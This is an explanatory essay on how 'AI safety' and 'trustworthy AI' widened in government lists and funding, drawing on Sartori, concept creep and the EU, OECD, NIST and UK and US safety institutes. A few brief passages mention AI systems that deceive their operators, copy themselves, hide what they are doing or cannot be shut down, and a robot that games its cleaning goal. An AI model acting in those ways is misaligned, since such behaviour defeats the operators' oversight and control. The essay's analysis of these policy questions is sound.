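# How "AI safety" and "trustworthy AI" widened in government funding language

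## Conceptual stretching and the path from policy to research grant

For roughly a decade, governments have funded some artificial intelligence (AI) research under labels such as "AI safety" and "trustworthy AI". "AI safety" in the narrow sense means work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. In the broad sense, it means work to prevent or reduce any harm that AI systems cause. "Trustworthy AI" is the official label for AI that has a listed set of desirable properties, usually including safety. Over the decade, officials came to use these labels to cover fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and catastrophic risk together.

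The wording of a funding programme affects who receives the money. A legislator may vote for an AI safety programme after hearing about AI that escapes human control, and the programme may then fund a study of bias in mortgage lending. That may be a reasonable reading of what the legislator voted for, or the word "safety" may no longer match the reason for spending the money. Deciding which is true requires a test for when a broadened term has lost its meaning, which political scientists have been working on since 1970, and some knowledge of how official language reaches laboratories.

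### Five concerns under one label

Fairness means that a system's errors and benefits do not fall unjustly on some groups of people. A hiring program that ranks women below equally qualified men is unfair. Privacy means that people control what others learn about them, so a hospital's diagnostic model should not let a stranger recover a patient's record. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs or surroundings differ from those it was trained on, as when a self-driving car recognises a snow-covered stop sign. Explainability means that people can get an understandable account of why a system produced an output, such as which part of a scan led it to report a tumour. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or permanent loss of human control. The standard examples are an AI system that helps someone make a pandemic virus and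 one that its operators can no longer shut down.

A system can be fair and private without showing whether people could control a more capable one. Suppose a bank builds a model that approves or refuses loans. Among applicants who would repay, it approves the same share from every ethnic group, and nobody can extract a customer's records from it. The model is fair, by one common measure, and private. But it only turns a few dozen numbers into a score. It cannot write software, make plans or copy itself to another computer, so its good behaviour is no evidence about whether people could keep control of a system that can. Conversely, a powerful system that obeys its operators perfectly may discriminate if they tell it to. The aims sometimes conflict as well. To check the loan model for fairness, the bank needs to know its applicants' ethnicity, which a strict privacy rule would keep out of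 its files.

### When a wider term is a stretched term

In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970), the Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori noted that the world had about 80 states in 1946 and expected it to have 150 before long. Scholars who had built their vocabulary on Western politics now wanted it to cover all of them. Most took what he called the line of least resistance and kept the old words but let their meanings become vague.

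Sartori described the damage from conceptual stretching with two terms from logic. The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the set of properties a thing must have for the word to apply. The extension of "civil service" is all the civil services there are, and its intension includes a modern state for the officials to serve. A word that requires fewer properties applies to more things, and Sartori pictured removing properties as climbing a ladder of abstraction. His example, borrowed from the sociologist Neil Smelser, is a scholar who wants to compare how societies run their affairs. The scholar cannot use "civil service" for a society without a formal state. "Administration" drops the tie to the modern state and covers more societies, though it keeps some attributes of a bureaucracy. "Staff", a term of Max Weber's, drops those as well and fits nearly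 any political arrangement. The scholar loses detail at each step, but a reader can see exactly which properties were dropped. In Mair's (2008) version of the rule, scholars have to lighten a concept before it can travel farther.

Conceptual stretching is an attempt to apply a word more widely without giving up any of its meaning. The scholar uses the word for new cases and does not say which of its defining properties they lack. Sartori's best example is "participation". In Western democracies, the word meant that citizens took part in politics voluntarily. Its opposite, "mobilization", came from military language and meant that the authorities set a passive population in motion. Scholars who compared countries across the world began to use "participation" for both.

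For example, a table of voter turnout might compare a democracy where 60 per cent of adults vote by choice with a dictatorship where local officials march 98 per cent of adults to the polls. The dictatorship would appear to have more participation, but only because the scholar used one word for two things, a move that Sartori called terminological camouflage. The scholar could instead have picked a wider term, such as "political activity", and stated that it covers forced acts as well as free ones.

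Sartori wanted a term, however general it became, to keep at least one fairly precise property. Failing that, its users must be able to say what it excludes. He thought "group" had failed even this test, because the theorists who explained all of politics through groups never said what a group was not, so they could never find a case that did not fit. He allowed that such a word still works as a tag or a chapter heading. That may be all a budget office needs, but a reviewer deciding whether a proposal belongs in a programme needs a more precise term. So does anyone who later adds up the spending, because they have to settle what the term covers before they can count it.

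By this standard, the broad sense of "AI safety" is not stretched merely because it is broad. Someone who moves from "catastrophic harm from advanced AI" to "any harm that AI systems cause" drops two properties, the scale of the harm and the advanced state of the system. The broad sense still excludes work such as building a faster chip or a stronger chess program. The problem arises when a government uses the narrow sense to justify funding and the broad sense to spend it, for example by citing loss of control in a speech and then funding work on loan approvals, without anyone mentioning that the two properties have been dropped.

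### Categories whose members share no single property

Sartori assumed that all members of a proper category share its defining properties. *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited* (Collier and Mahon, 1993) works out what happens if they do not. If six cases each have five of six attributes, and each lacks a different one, a scholar might start by defining the category by the first case's five attributes. The second case lacks one of these, so the careful scholar drops it, leaving four. The third case reduces the list to three, the fourth to two, the fifth to one, and the sixth leaves the category with no defining attributes, even though any two of the six cases share four.

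Philosophers, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, call this pattern a family resemblance because relatives can look alike even when no single feature is common to all of them. Collier and Mahon found a real example in "corporatism", a word for arrangements in which the state structures, subsidises and controls organised interests such as labour unions. For decades the term described labour relations in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico reasonably well, although the mix of features varied by country.

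They also drew on work in cognitive science about radial categories, in which a central example has a full set of traits and each variant has only some of them. On one account of "democracy", the full set is effective participation, limits on state power, and relative social and economic equality; "liberal democracy" has the first two and "popular democracy" the first and last. Adding an adjective to a radial category lets it cover more cases without stretching the concept. A country with competitive elections but few other democratic institutions is called an "electoral democracy", so that readers don't expect the other traits.

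So a broad label may be a good one even if its members share no single property, and "trustworthy AI" could be an example. But Collier and Mahon ask the scholar to work out how the attributes relate to each other, since that relation justifies keeping them under one word. For the five AI concerns, someone would have to show that progress on one tends to help with another, or that the same methods serve several. The loan model suggests that progress on one concern will not automatically help with another, though a technique that explains a credit score might, with a lot more work, help to explain why a far more capable system did what it did.

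### Concept creep

Sartori was criticizing choices that scholars make. Words for harm also widen over decades without anyone deciding to widen them, a process the psychologist Nick Haslam (2016) named in *Concept Creep*. Creep is horizontal when a word spreads to new kinds of harm and vertical when it spreads to milder harm. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. The word then spread horizontally to adults in workplaces, to shunning and to the internet, and vertically to acts that were neither intentional nor repeated and to victims with at least as much power as the bully.

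The evidence for creep is better for some words than for others. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, describe a computer analysis of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018, which found that some concepts of harm had broadened. "Addiction", for example, drifted away from substances and towards behaviour such as gaming. Vertical creep is harder to find. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reports mixed results for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma. Psychiatric diagnosis, where popular critics had been most certain of a general slide, gave a similar surprise. Researchers pooled studies that had diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the profession's manual, from 1980 to 2013, and found no overall loosening of the criteria, although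 a few diagnoses such as autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder did expand. A claim that a word has crept therefore needs checking word by word, and separately for each direction. (Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, make the claim about AI safety.)

Creep is the widening of a word's meaning, and stretching is a failure to account for that change properly. If a profession widens a word openly and gives a new definition each time, the word has crept without being stretched. Haslam thinks creep has mixed effects. A wider concept of abuse helps people notice neglected children, but it may also make them oversensitive to minor harms or lead them to take severe ones less seriously.

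Eve Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, doubts that widening a word's meaning does much damage to communication. People who need to be exact can say "street harassment" or "slightly racist", and they are good at inventing new phrases when the old ones fail. She argues that wider usage can instead change which problems a community prioritizes when it hands out funding, time and space. If she is right, clear language inside a grant agency does little to prevent that shift. Everyone there may know that a fairness study and a loss-of-control study are different, but the two still compete for the same money.

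### Umbrella terms and the case of nanotechnology

An umbrella term is one label for several research aims that scientists could pursue and governments could fund separately. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, argue that such terms link policy goals to research. Scientists offer promises in return for money, and policy makers want to spend that money on research they can defend as useful. A term that suits both sides helps them reach an agreement, and once they have built programmes and institutes around it, neither side can easily do without it.

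Nanotechnology is their fullest case. The word was in use in the 1990s, but many scientists working at that scale were happy to call their subject materials science or chemistry. In 1997 Mihail Roco, an adviser at the US National Science Foundation, organised a meeting to bring together scattered work from different agencies. An interagency group spent 1998 on a common vision, and in early 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Scientists began to stress the word in their funding proposals, and more institutes put it in their names. Publishers had launched 18 journals in the field by 1998 and 165 by 2010. Other governments compared their spending with America's and decided they must not fall behind.

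Policy also influenced the science in turn. After the first years of rather indiscriminate funding, politicians wanted results for their money. A Dutch consortium that ran from 2003 to 2010 presented its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to tie a large part of its work to energy, water, health and food, and came under political pressure to spend 15 per cent of its budget on research related to the risks of nanotechnology.

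Eric Drexler had promoted the word "nanotechnology" since the 1980s as the name for a visionary programme to manufacture things molecule by molecule. Once substantial funding arrived, it mattered who could use the name, and mainstream scientists began calling Drexler's programme science fiction. He replied that theirs was the superficial kind of nanotechnology, but he lost the dispute, and the word came to refer mainly to their work.

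Rip and Voß do not estimate how much of the newly labelled research was new. In their other case, research on sustainability, they describe a grey zone between projects designed for the goal and existing projects relabelled only to become eligible for funding. Their account is a history by two scholars who were active in both fields, and it shows that relabelling happens but not how often. Estimating how often it happens in AI would require examining AI grants.

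### From law to award

An official phrase typically passes through several documents on its way to a research grant. The details differ between countries, but the American process runs roughly as follows. Congress passes a law, or the president signs an executive order, which is a binding instruction to federal agencies (it can redirect effort, but only Congress can provide new money). Officials then write a national strategy that breaks the goal into research priorities. The White House issues budget guidance on what agencies should favour when they draft their spending requests. An agency such as the National Science Foundation then publishes a solicitation, a call for research proposals, with a scope clause that sets out which proposals are eligible. Researchers write proposals to fit the call. Outside experts review them, agency staff weigh the reviews, and the agency makes its awards.

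In practice, the sequence is less orderly. Agencies run some programmes for years without new instructions, and scientists help write the strategies that later fund their work. In June 1999, months before Clinton's announcement, the chemist Richard Smalley told a House of Representatives committee that nanotechnology was about to bring a golden era.

The loan model shows how a phrase's meaning can change between legislation and a research grant. Suppose that legislators who fear losing control of advanced AI vote money for "trustworthy AI". The officials who write the strategy define the phrase by a list of properties that includes fairness and privacy. A programme officer copies the list into a solicitation and invites work on any item, so each added item makes more proposals eligible. A computer scientist who has studied credit scoring for ten years reads the call, adds a paragraph about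 trust, and applies. The reviewers like the project and the agency funds it. Everyone has used the phrase as the document in front of them defined it, but the officials' list left out the legislators' reason for spending the money, and neither the applicant nor the reviewers had any cause to look for it.

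## How "trustworthy AI" became a list of properties

The list that the imagined programme officer copied is based on real ones. Between 2019 and 2023, a European Union expert group, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the White House and the US standards agency each published an account of "trustworthy AI" in the form of a list.

Governments wanted people to use AI, which helps to explain why they defined trustworthy AI as a list of properties. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, call the emphasis on trust strategic, because people who trust AI will use it more and so release its economic value. The governments behind the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) agreed that trustworthiness is a key factor in the adoption of AI, and hoped to make it a selling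 point in world markets. But people hold back from AI for different reasons. One person fears that a hiring program will discriminate, and another that a hospital will leak her records. A definition meant to win both over has to include fairness and privacy, whether or not the research on the two has anything in common. One answer to Collier and Mahon's question of how the items relate is therefore that the public worries about all of them.

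### Four lists

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members, which presented its Ethics Guidelines in April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and a system should meet seven requirements:

- human oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and step in
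- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and sound management of data
- transparency, including explanations of decisions
- fairness, diversity and non-discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability, with redress for people a system has harmed

The group, known as the AI HLEG, listed ten requirements in its draft of December 2018, in alphabetical order to stress that they mattered equally. Robustness and safety were separate items in that draft. The final version combines them in one requirement that also covers security, accuracy and reproducibility. It also adds a requirement on well-being, which mentions future generations, though mostly in connection with the environment.

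The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted five AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. The current principles are inclusive growth and well-being; respect for law, human rights and democracy, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD considers a system safe if it functions appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, and poses no "unreasonable" risk. The 2024 revision, partly a response to generative AI, added language on misinformation and deliberate misuse, and a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

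President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020 to govern how federal agencies use AI outside defence and national security. Its nine principles require an agency's AI to be lawful and respectful of the nation's values; purposeful and performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable. The order includes fairness and privacy under lawfulness, by referring to laws on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, rather than as separate principles.

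The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, wrote its list on the instructions of Congress. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) gives a trustworthy system seven characteristics: safety; validity and reliability; protection of privacy; security and resilience; transparency and accountability; interpretability and explainability; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST took its definition of safety from an international standard, which requires that the system not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. More than 240 organisations contributed to the framework over 18 months, according to NIST's overview page.

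That wording was still current in August 2026, when the NIST website listed the same seven characteristics as in 2023 below a notice that a revised version was in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction does not mention fairness or bias, so the revision may or may not keep the seventh characteristic.

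| Concern | European Commission's expert group, 2019 | OECD, 2019, revised 2024 | Executive Order 13960, 2020 | NIST, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Own item, with diversity and non-discrimination | Part of human rights and democratic values | Only through civil rights law | Own item |
| Privacy | Own item, with data governance | Part of human rights and democratic values | Only through privacy law | Own item |
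| Robustness | Shares an item with safety | Shares an item with security and safety | Spread over "reliable" and "resilient" | Spread over "reliable" and "resilient" |
| Explainability | Part of transparency | Shares an item with transparency | Own item ("understandable") | Own item, with interpretability |
| Catastrophic risk | No item; short passage on long-term concerns | Absent | Absent | No item; one reference, as a reason to stop |
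| *Safety, as a word on the list* | Shares an item with robustness | Shares an item with robustness and security | Shares an item with security and resilience | Own item |

Catastrophic risk is not an item on any of the lists. The EU group discussed it briefly under longer-term concerns, which it thought should be assessed regularly. NIST mentioned it in a passage on setting priorities, which says that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the risks can be managed. NIST did not define "catastrophic risks". Its supplement on generative AI, which it wrote in 2024 under Executive Order 14110, goes further and covers AI systems helping people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

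All four bodies wanted people to be able to switch a system off. For the bank's loan model, that takes little more than a written procedure and someone with the authority to use it. Researchers who work on AI safety in the narrow sense ask a harder question, whether the procedure would still work on a system that could copy itself elsewhere or hide what it was doing. None of the lists includes that problem, although a generous reader could put it under human oversight or safety.

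### Whether a system needs every property

All four bodies came close to requiring a system to meet every item on their lists before it counts as trustworthy, though some allowed more leeway than others.

The EU group called its seven requirements equally important and said trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. It expected conflicts, and said developers should identify each trade-off, reason about it openly and document their choice. If they found no ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. The OECD described its principles as complementary and wanted readers to consider them "as a whole", but it offered no method for resolving conflicts and softened many provisions with phrases such as "where feasible". Executive Order 13960 required agencies to follow all nine of its principles. The closest it came to a rule on trade-offs was saying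 that the benefits of an AI application should significantly outweigh its risks.

NIST discusses these trade-offs most fully. It calls several combinations undesirable, including "highly secure but unfair systems" and accurate ones that nobody can interpret, and says trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. But it accepts that not every characteristic matters in every setting, and it leaves the balance to the organisations involved, which should consider the context and consult widely. Neither NIST nor the EU group says how the bank with the loan model should balance checking for fairness against protecting privacy, so the bank must work that out itself and, under the EU guidelines, record its answer.

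*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, is stricter and turns such a list into a pass-or-fail assessment. An assessor first decides how much protection an application needs on each dimension. If an unacceptable risk remains on any dimension where the need is medium or high, the application cannot count as trustworthy, however well it does on the others. If the remaining risks are negligible on all those dimensions, it passes. If the risks fall between these two levels, the assessor may still pass it, but only after showing that they come from conflicting goals that the developer could hardly avoid, and explaining the priorities chosen.

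### Metzinger and the red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, sat on the EU group and publicly criticised what it produced. His fullest account is in *No red lines*, an article by the journalists Klöver and Fanta. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define what nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and produced a list that included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI that conceals what it is. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines", and the final text contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable".

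The public draft supports part of this. By December 2018 the AI HLEG had titled the relevant section "Critical concerns raised by AI" and noted there that members disagreed about how serious the concerns were. The section covers all of Metzinger's topics but does not flatly prohibit any of them. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers in the group. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 from industry, including its lobby associations. That is half the group, too few to outvote the rest but easily enough to block the consensus the group was aiming for.

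Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, endorsed Metzinger's complaint. His support is not fully independent, since he mentions in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) that he and Metzinger had drafted text together that the group did not adopt. By contrast, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry lobby association DIGITALEUROPE, praised the result in its *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) as a breakthrough by a very diverse group. She declined to comment to the journalists on the deletion of the red lines.

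The passage on long-term risk has a different history, and it matters more for what later counted as trustworthy AI. The AI HLEG's draft described an AI that builds ever more capable successors without supervision and might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had put those values in carefully. The draft gave this a very low probability but suggested that society should "invest resources" in reducing uncertainty about such risks. According to Klöver and Fanta, the objections came from two academics who work on ethics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. The final guidelines dropped the suggestion about investing resources but kept a short paragraph and a footnote recording that many members found such scenarios unrealistic. The journalists therefore overstate the outcome when they write that the section disappeared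 completely. Industry pressure explains the loss of the red lines much better than it explains the near-absence of catastrophic risk, which many experts in 2019 did not take seriously.

Metzinger accused the companies and governments involved of "ethics washing", by which he meant holding ethical debates to delay or replace regulation. The EU nevertheless adopted the AI Act in 2024, after the Commission proposed it in 2021. The Act bans some kinds of social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition, so two of the deleted red lines became law in some form. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) calls the guidelines the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness. Although he was disappointed with them, Metzinger thought they were the best text on the subject in the world.

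His deeper objection was to the label itself. In a newspaper column excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that an unethical company or government that acquires good, robust AI will behave unethically with more success. One reply, *Keep Trusting*, defends the notion by separating trust in AI systems from trust between people, while conceding that nobody agrees on what makes a system trustworthy. That distinction may justify the word, but it doesn't address Metzinger's practical point that most of the listed properties belong to the system, which can have them while its owner uses it to do harm.

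### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the European Commission conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposal prohibited systems whose risks the Commission considered unacceptable and required that the remaining risks of "high-risk" systems be acceptable. A high-risk system would undergo an assessment before it went on the market, and passing it would establish a high level of trustworthiness. Laux and colleagues trace the conflation back to the Ethics Guidelines, which refer to preventing "unacceptable harm".

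They have two main objections. First, the proposal would leave the developer, who wants to sell the product, to make most of the judgments about what is acceptable. Second, an institution earns and keeps trustworthiness over time, so an assessment before the sale cannot establish it. If a welfare office buys a program that flags possible fraud, and the program passes its assessment, whether claimants should trust it still depends a good deal on what the office does afterwards, such as whether it hears appeals and corrects its mistakes. People will not necessarily trust an institution more because it behaves more openly, either. Public mistrust of scientists seems to have grown when Britain began to require detailed annual reports on the use of animals in laboratories.

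The evidence for this is a review of 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector. The Act was still a proposal, so the review could not test how citizens respond to systems approved under it. Other scholars are less troubled by the link between trust and risk. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) compares the Commission's rule, which was to reduce risks as far as possible, with the European Parliament's more open weighing of costs and benefits. It favours the Parliament's version and argues that judgements of acceptability can support trust if the people who make them have legitimacy. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, read the Act as a whole system of governance, in which a risk category and a certification mark act as proxies for trustworthiness and human regulators oversee the certification. This reading fairly answers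 the charge that the EU reduced trust to a single verdict. It is a weaker answer to the worry about developers judging their own products, which *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* largely shares, given its condition of legitimacy.

### Using the lists to choose research

Both sides in that dispute assume there is a system to assess, and most of the lists rest on the same assumption. NIST addressed organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The European Commission says the EU group's later self-assessment checklist, published in July 2020, is for developers and deployers. Executive Order 13960 excluded research and development, though its principles were meant to inform research aimed at future government uses.

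The OECD is the exception because it also gave advice on public spending. It recommended that governments consider long-term investment in research on trustworthy AI, focusing on "challenging technical issues" and on social, legal and ethical implications. Almost any machine learning project involves a challenging technical issue, so that phrase does little to narrow what governments might fund.

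Under these lists, a trustworthy system must have every property, but an agency choosing research can't sensibly require every project to study them all. A finished loan model can be fair, private, robust and explainable at once. A three-year project usually studies one of these properties, and a funder who demanded all of them would get proposals that did each one badly. So the agency accepts work on any property, and NIST's rule about the weakest characteristic no longer applies. A programme could then fund eleven projects on robustness and nine on fairness, all of them research on trustworthy AI, and do nothing for privacy or explainability. The agency could prevent this by reserving part of its total grant money for each property, but it would have to decide to do so itself, since none of the four texts includes this requirement.

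The weighting of the items is also lost. NIST and the EU group both relied on context to determine which properties matter most. Privacy, for example, matters a great deal in a hospital but hardly at all in a program that sorts gravel. Early research often has no such context yet, so a reviewer choosing between a study of fairness and a study of shutdown procedures can tell from the list that both qualify, but not which the programme needs more.

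Finally, the lists set thresholds that apply to systems but not to research projects. A system with an unacceptable risk fails, but researchers only have to promise some improvement. Most machine learning research already tries to make systems more "valid and reliable", which NIST treated as the base for all its other characteristics. For example, a team that makes an image classifier err less often on blurred photographs has made it more reliable. If improving any one characteristic on NIST's list is enough, this counts as research on trustworthy AI, even if the team never considered what harm the errors might do.

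## How "AI safety" widened to cover bias, privacy and extinction

The four lists of trustworthy AI include safety as one property among several, with fairness and privacy listed separately. In late 2023 governments also began to use "safety" as a name for the whole list. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute, and officials asked the institutes to work on bias and privacy as well as the risks of biological weapons or loss of human control.

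People who work on AI disagree about who changed the meaning of "AI safety". Some think that governments and researchers on bias broadened a term that belonged to people worried about extinction. Others think the term was always broad and that the British government tried to narrow it. The answer depends partly on which earlier use of "safety" one starts from.

### Safety engineering and the fear of extinction

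Engineers had a definition of safety long before anyone applied the word to AI. According to Fearnley and Habli, engineers consider a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers can rarely remove it completely, so someone has to judge how much is acceptable for each machine and setting. International standards for electronic control systems and for cars are based on this idea, as is the definition that NIST borrowed for its framework. An engineer would call brakes that fail once in a thousand stops unsafe, but would not normally use that word for a loan model that unjustly refuses a woman a mortgage, because the refusal injures nobody and damages nothing.

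The fear that machines might escape human control has a separate history, which *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces to cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the catastrophe of machine dominance drew closer as machines became more efficient. By the 2010s a small community was working on the problem, and around 2015 it adopted the name "AI safety".

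David Krueger, a machine learning researcher and long-standing member of that community, thinks the choice was tactical. He says its members wanted to make the fear of extinction respectable by grouping it with more ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper about accidents in machine learning systems, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean. The wider term had some justification, since the designers of both the robot and a hypothetical superintelligence could specify a goal that leaves out something they care about. A method that fixes one might help with the other, and Collier and Mahon wanted the problems in a broad category to be related in this way.

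Krueger is recalling the motives of people around him, and the paper is weak evidence for them because it would look much the same if its authors were only interested in robots. But his date fits other events. Nerlich (2024), in *AI safety*, also dates the start of the "AI safety wave" to 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for safety research and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI.

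The community then lost control of the term "AI safety". In 2021 Krueger wrote in his doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had become more popular and was more specific to extinction. Others promoted "AI existential safety" for the same reason. When Krueger became a founding research director at the British institute, his fellow director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. Drexler had similarly lost control of the term "nanotechnology" to mainstream scientists, but Krueger's community had invited the newcomers in.

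People working on AI safety still mostly left bias to others. Krueger remembers work on fairness, accountability and transparency, usually called "AI ethics", as almost entirely separate from work on self-driving cars, although people sometimes grouped the two as "short-term safety".

### A broad definition and a short agenda in Britain

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which introduced the planned summit to the public, noted that AI safety had no agreed definition and suggested defining it broadly as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, could affect one person or the whole world, and could be physical, psychological or economic.

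The officials had defined safety broadly, but on the same page they said the summit would concentrate on two risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. These were misuse, for example by someone planning a biological attack, and loss of control. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to domestic policy and to bodies such as the OECD, which were already working on them.

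In October 2023 the UK government also issued a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, which sorts the risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms include false information, lost jobs and bias. Fearnley and Habli treat the paper as evidence that AI now has to be acceptable on all three to count as safe. That reads a little too much into the paper, which carries a disclaimer that it is not government policy and describes its own coverage as incomplete. *Frontier AI* describes the overarching risk as a loss of trust that would deny people the technology's benefits, much the same worry that had shaped the lists of trustworthy AI.

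At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) that the signatories had stretched "safety" beyond catastrophe and threats to life and limb to include human rights and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, or "pretty much all values under the sun". He hoped this was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been too restrictive. He also wondered whether governments had wanted a politically neutral word that different factions could unite around. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024), he called the result a "highly unstructured list of concerns".

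Brent Mittelstadt, one of the scholars who had accused the European Commission of conflating trustworthiness with acceptable risk, made the opposite complaint on the same Oxford page. He thought the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and had ignored years of research on the harms of existing systems.

The declaration's wording partly supports both Tasioulas and Mittelstadt. It includes nearly everything Tasioulas mentions, but mostly outside the passages on safety. The signatories mentioned human rights and the development goals when describing what AI could help achieve. They later listed safety as one of about ten concerns that governments need to address, alongside fairness, privacy and transparency. Where they wrote specifically of "safety risks", they meant frontier models, misuse and control, as Mittelstadt said.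 Only the opening paragraph really blurs the terms, by calling for a kind of safety that also makes AI "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and Tasioulas is right about that phrase. In the rest of the text, the governments included many values in a document about safety without claiming that safety consists of them. That distinction is easy to lose when an official later cites the declaration to support a project on fairness.

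The British institute's founding paper goes further. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), ministers promised to test AI systems for four groups of "safety-relevant properties":

- abilities that would help someone misuse the system
- abilities that could worsen societal harms, including manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of the system's safeguards and cybersecurity
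- tendencies that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

A more detailed list in the same paper adds privacy harms to the second group. But the institute was to study only advanced AI. The narrow sense of "AI safety" differs from the broad one in covering only large-scale harms from advanced systems, and the government had dropped the requirement of scale but still required that the system be advanced. The institute could therefore study a leading chatbot that gives women worse career advice, but not the bank's loan model. After a year the AI Safety Institute was still testing for impacts on society as well as for cyber-attacks and chemical and biological misuse. The government has since renamed it the AI Security Institute.

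### The American institute

The US Department of Commerce announced its own AI safety institute, inside NIST, on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. According to the law firm summary *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Akin Gump, 2023), the institute would evaluate the "safety and trust" of advanced AI. Its work would cover standards for testing models, ways to authenticate AI-generated content and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and privacy-preserving AI.

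NIST also set up a consortium of outside organisations to help. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), gives the purpose as "safe and trustworthy" AI. The American Economic Association passed the call on to economists, with a list of the subjects in which consortium members could offer expertise. The list has at least 17 entries, including AI fairness, explainability, workforce skills and psychometrics. "AI Safety" and "Trustworthy AI" are separate entries, so an organisation could join the AI Safety Institute's consortium without offering expertise in what NIST listed as AI safety.

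The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of executives, academics and others that advised the White House, heard from two groups of experts in March 2024 and wanted the institute to keep this breadth. The committee concluded in its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) that "AI safety is expansive" and includes weak systems as well as powerful ones, and bias and discrimination as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear catastrophe. Unlike the British definition, this one doesn't require a system to be advanced, so it covers the loan model.

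The committee justified this breadth by appealing to safety engineering. It pointed to the collapse of the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where organisational failures mattered as well as equipment failures. Its best example is a self-driving car that does not recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians. This bias can kill someone, so it fits the engineers' definition of safety without widening it, but the same reasoning does not extend to a mortgage refusal.

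NAIAC warned against a narrow view of AI safety and defined it to cover "a broad spectrum of risk", but never named loss of human control, the risk that first made the term popular. It discussed weapons, described the evidence for catastrophic risks as largely speculative at the time, and mentioned alignment only as matching a system's outputs to its designers' intent. The committee asked for substantial federal funding for safety research under this broad definition, through NIST, the National Science Foundation and other agencies.

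### Fearnley and Habli on concept creep

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has crept horizontally and vertically. They measure the change from the engineers' definition, noting that much AI safety research borrows its methods from engineering, that industry already applies the definition through its standards, and that engineers broadly agree on what it means.

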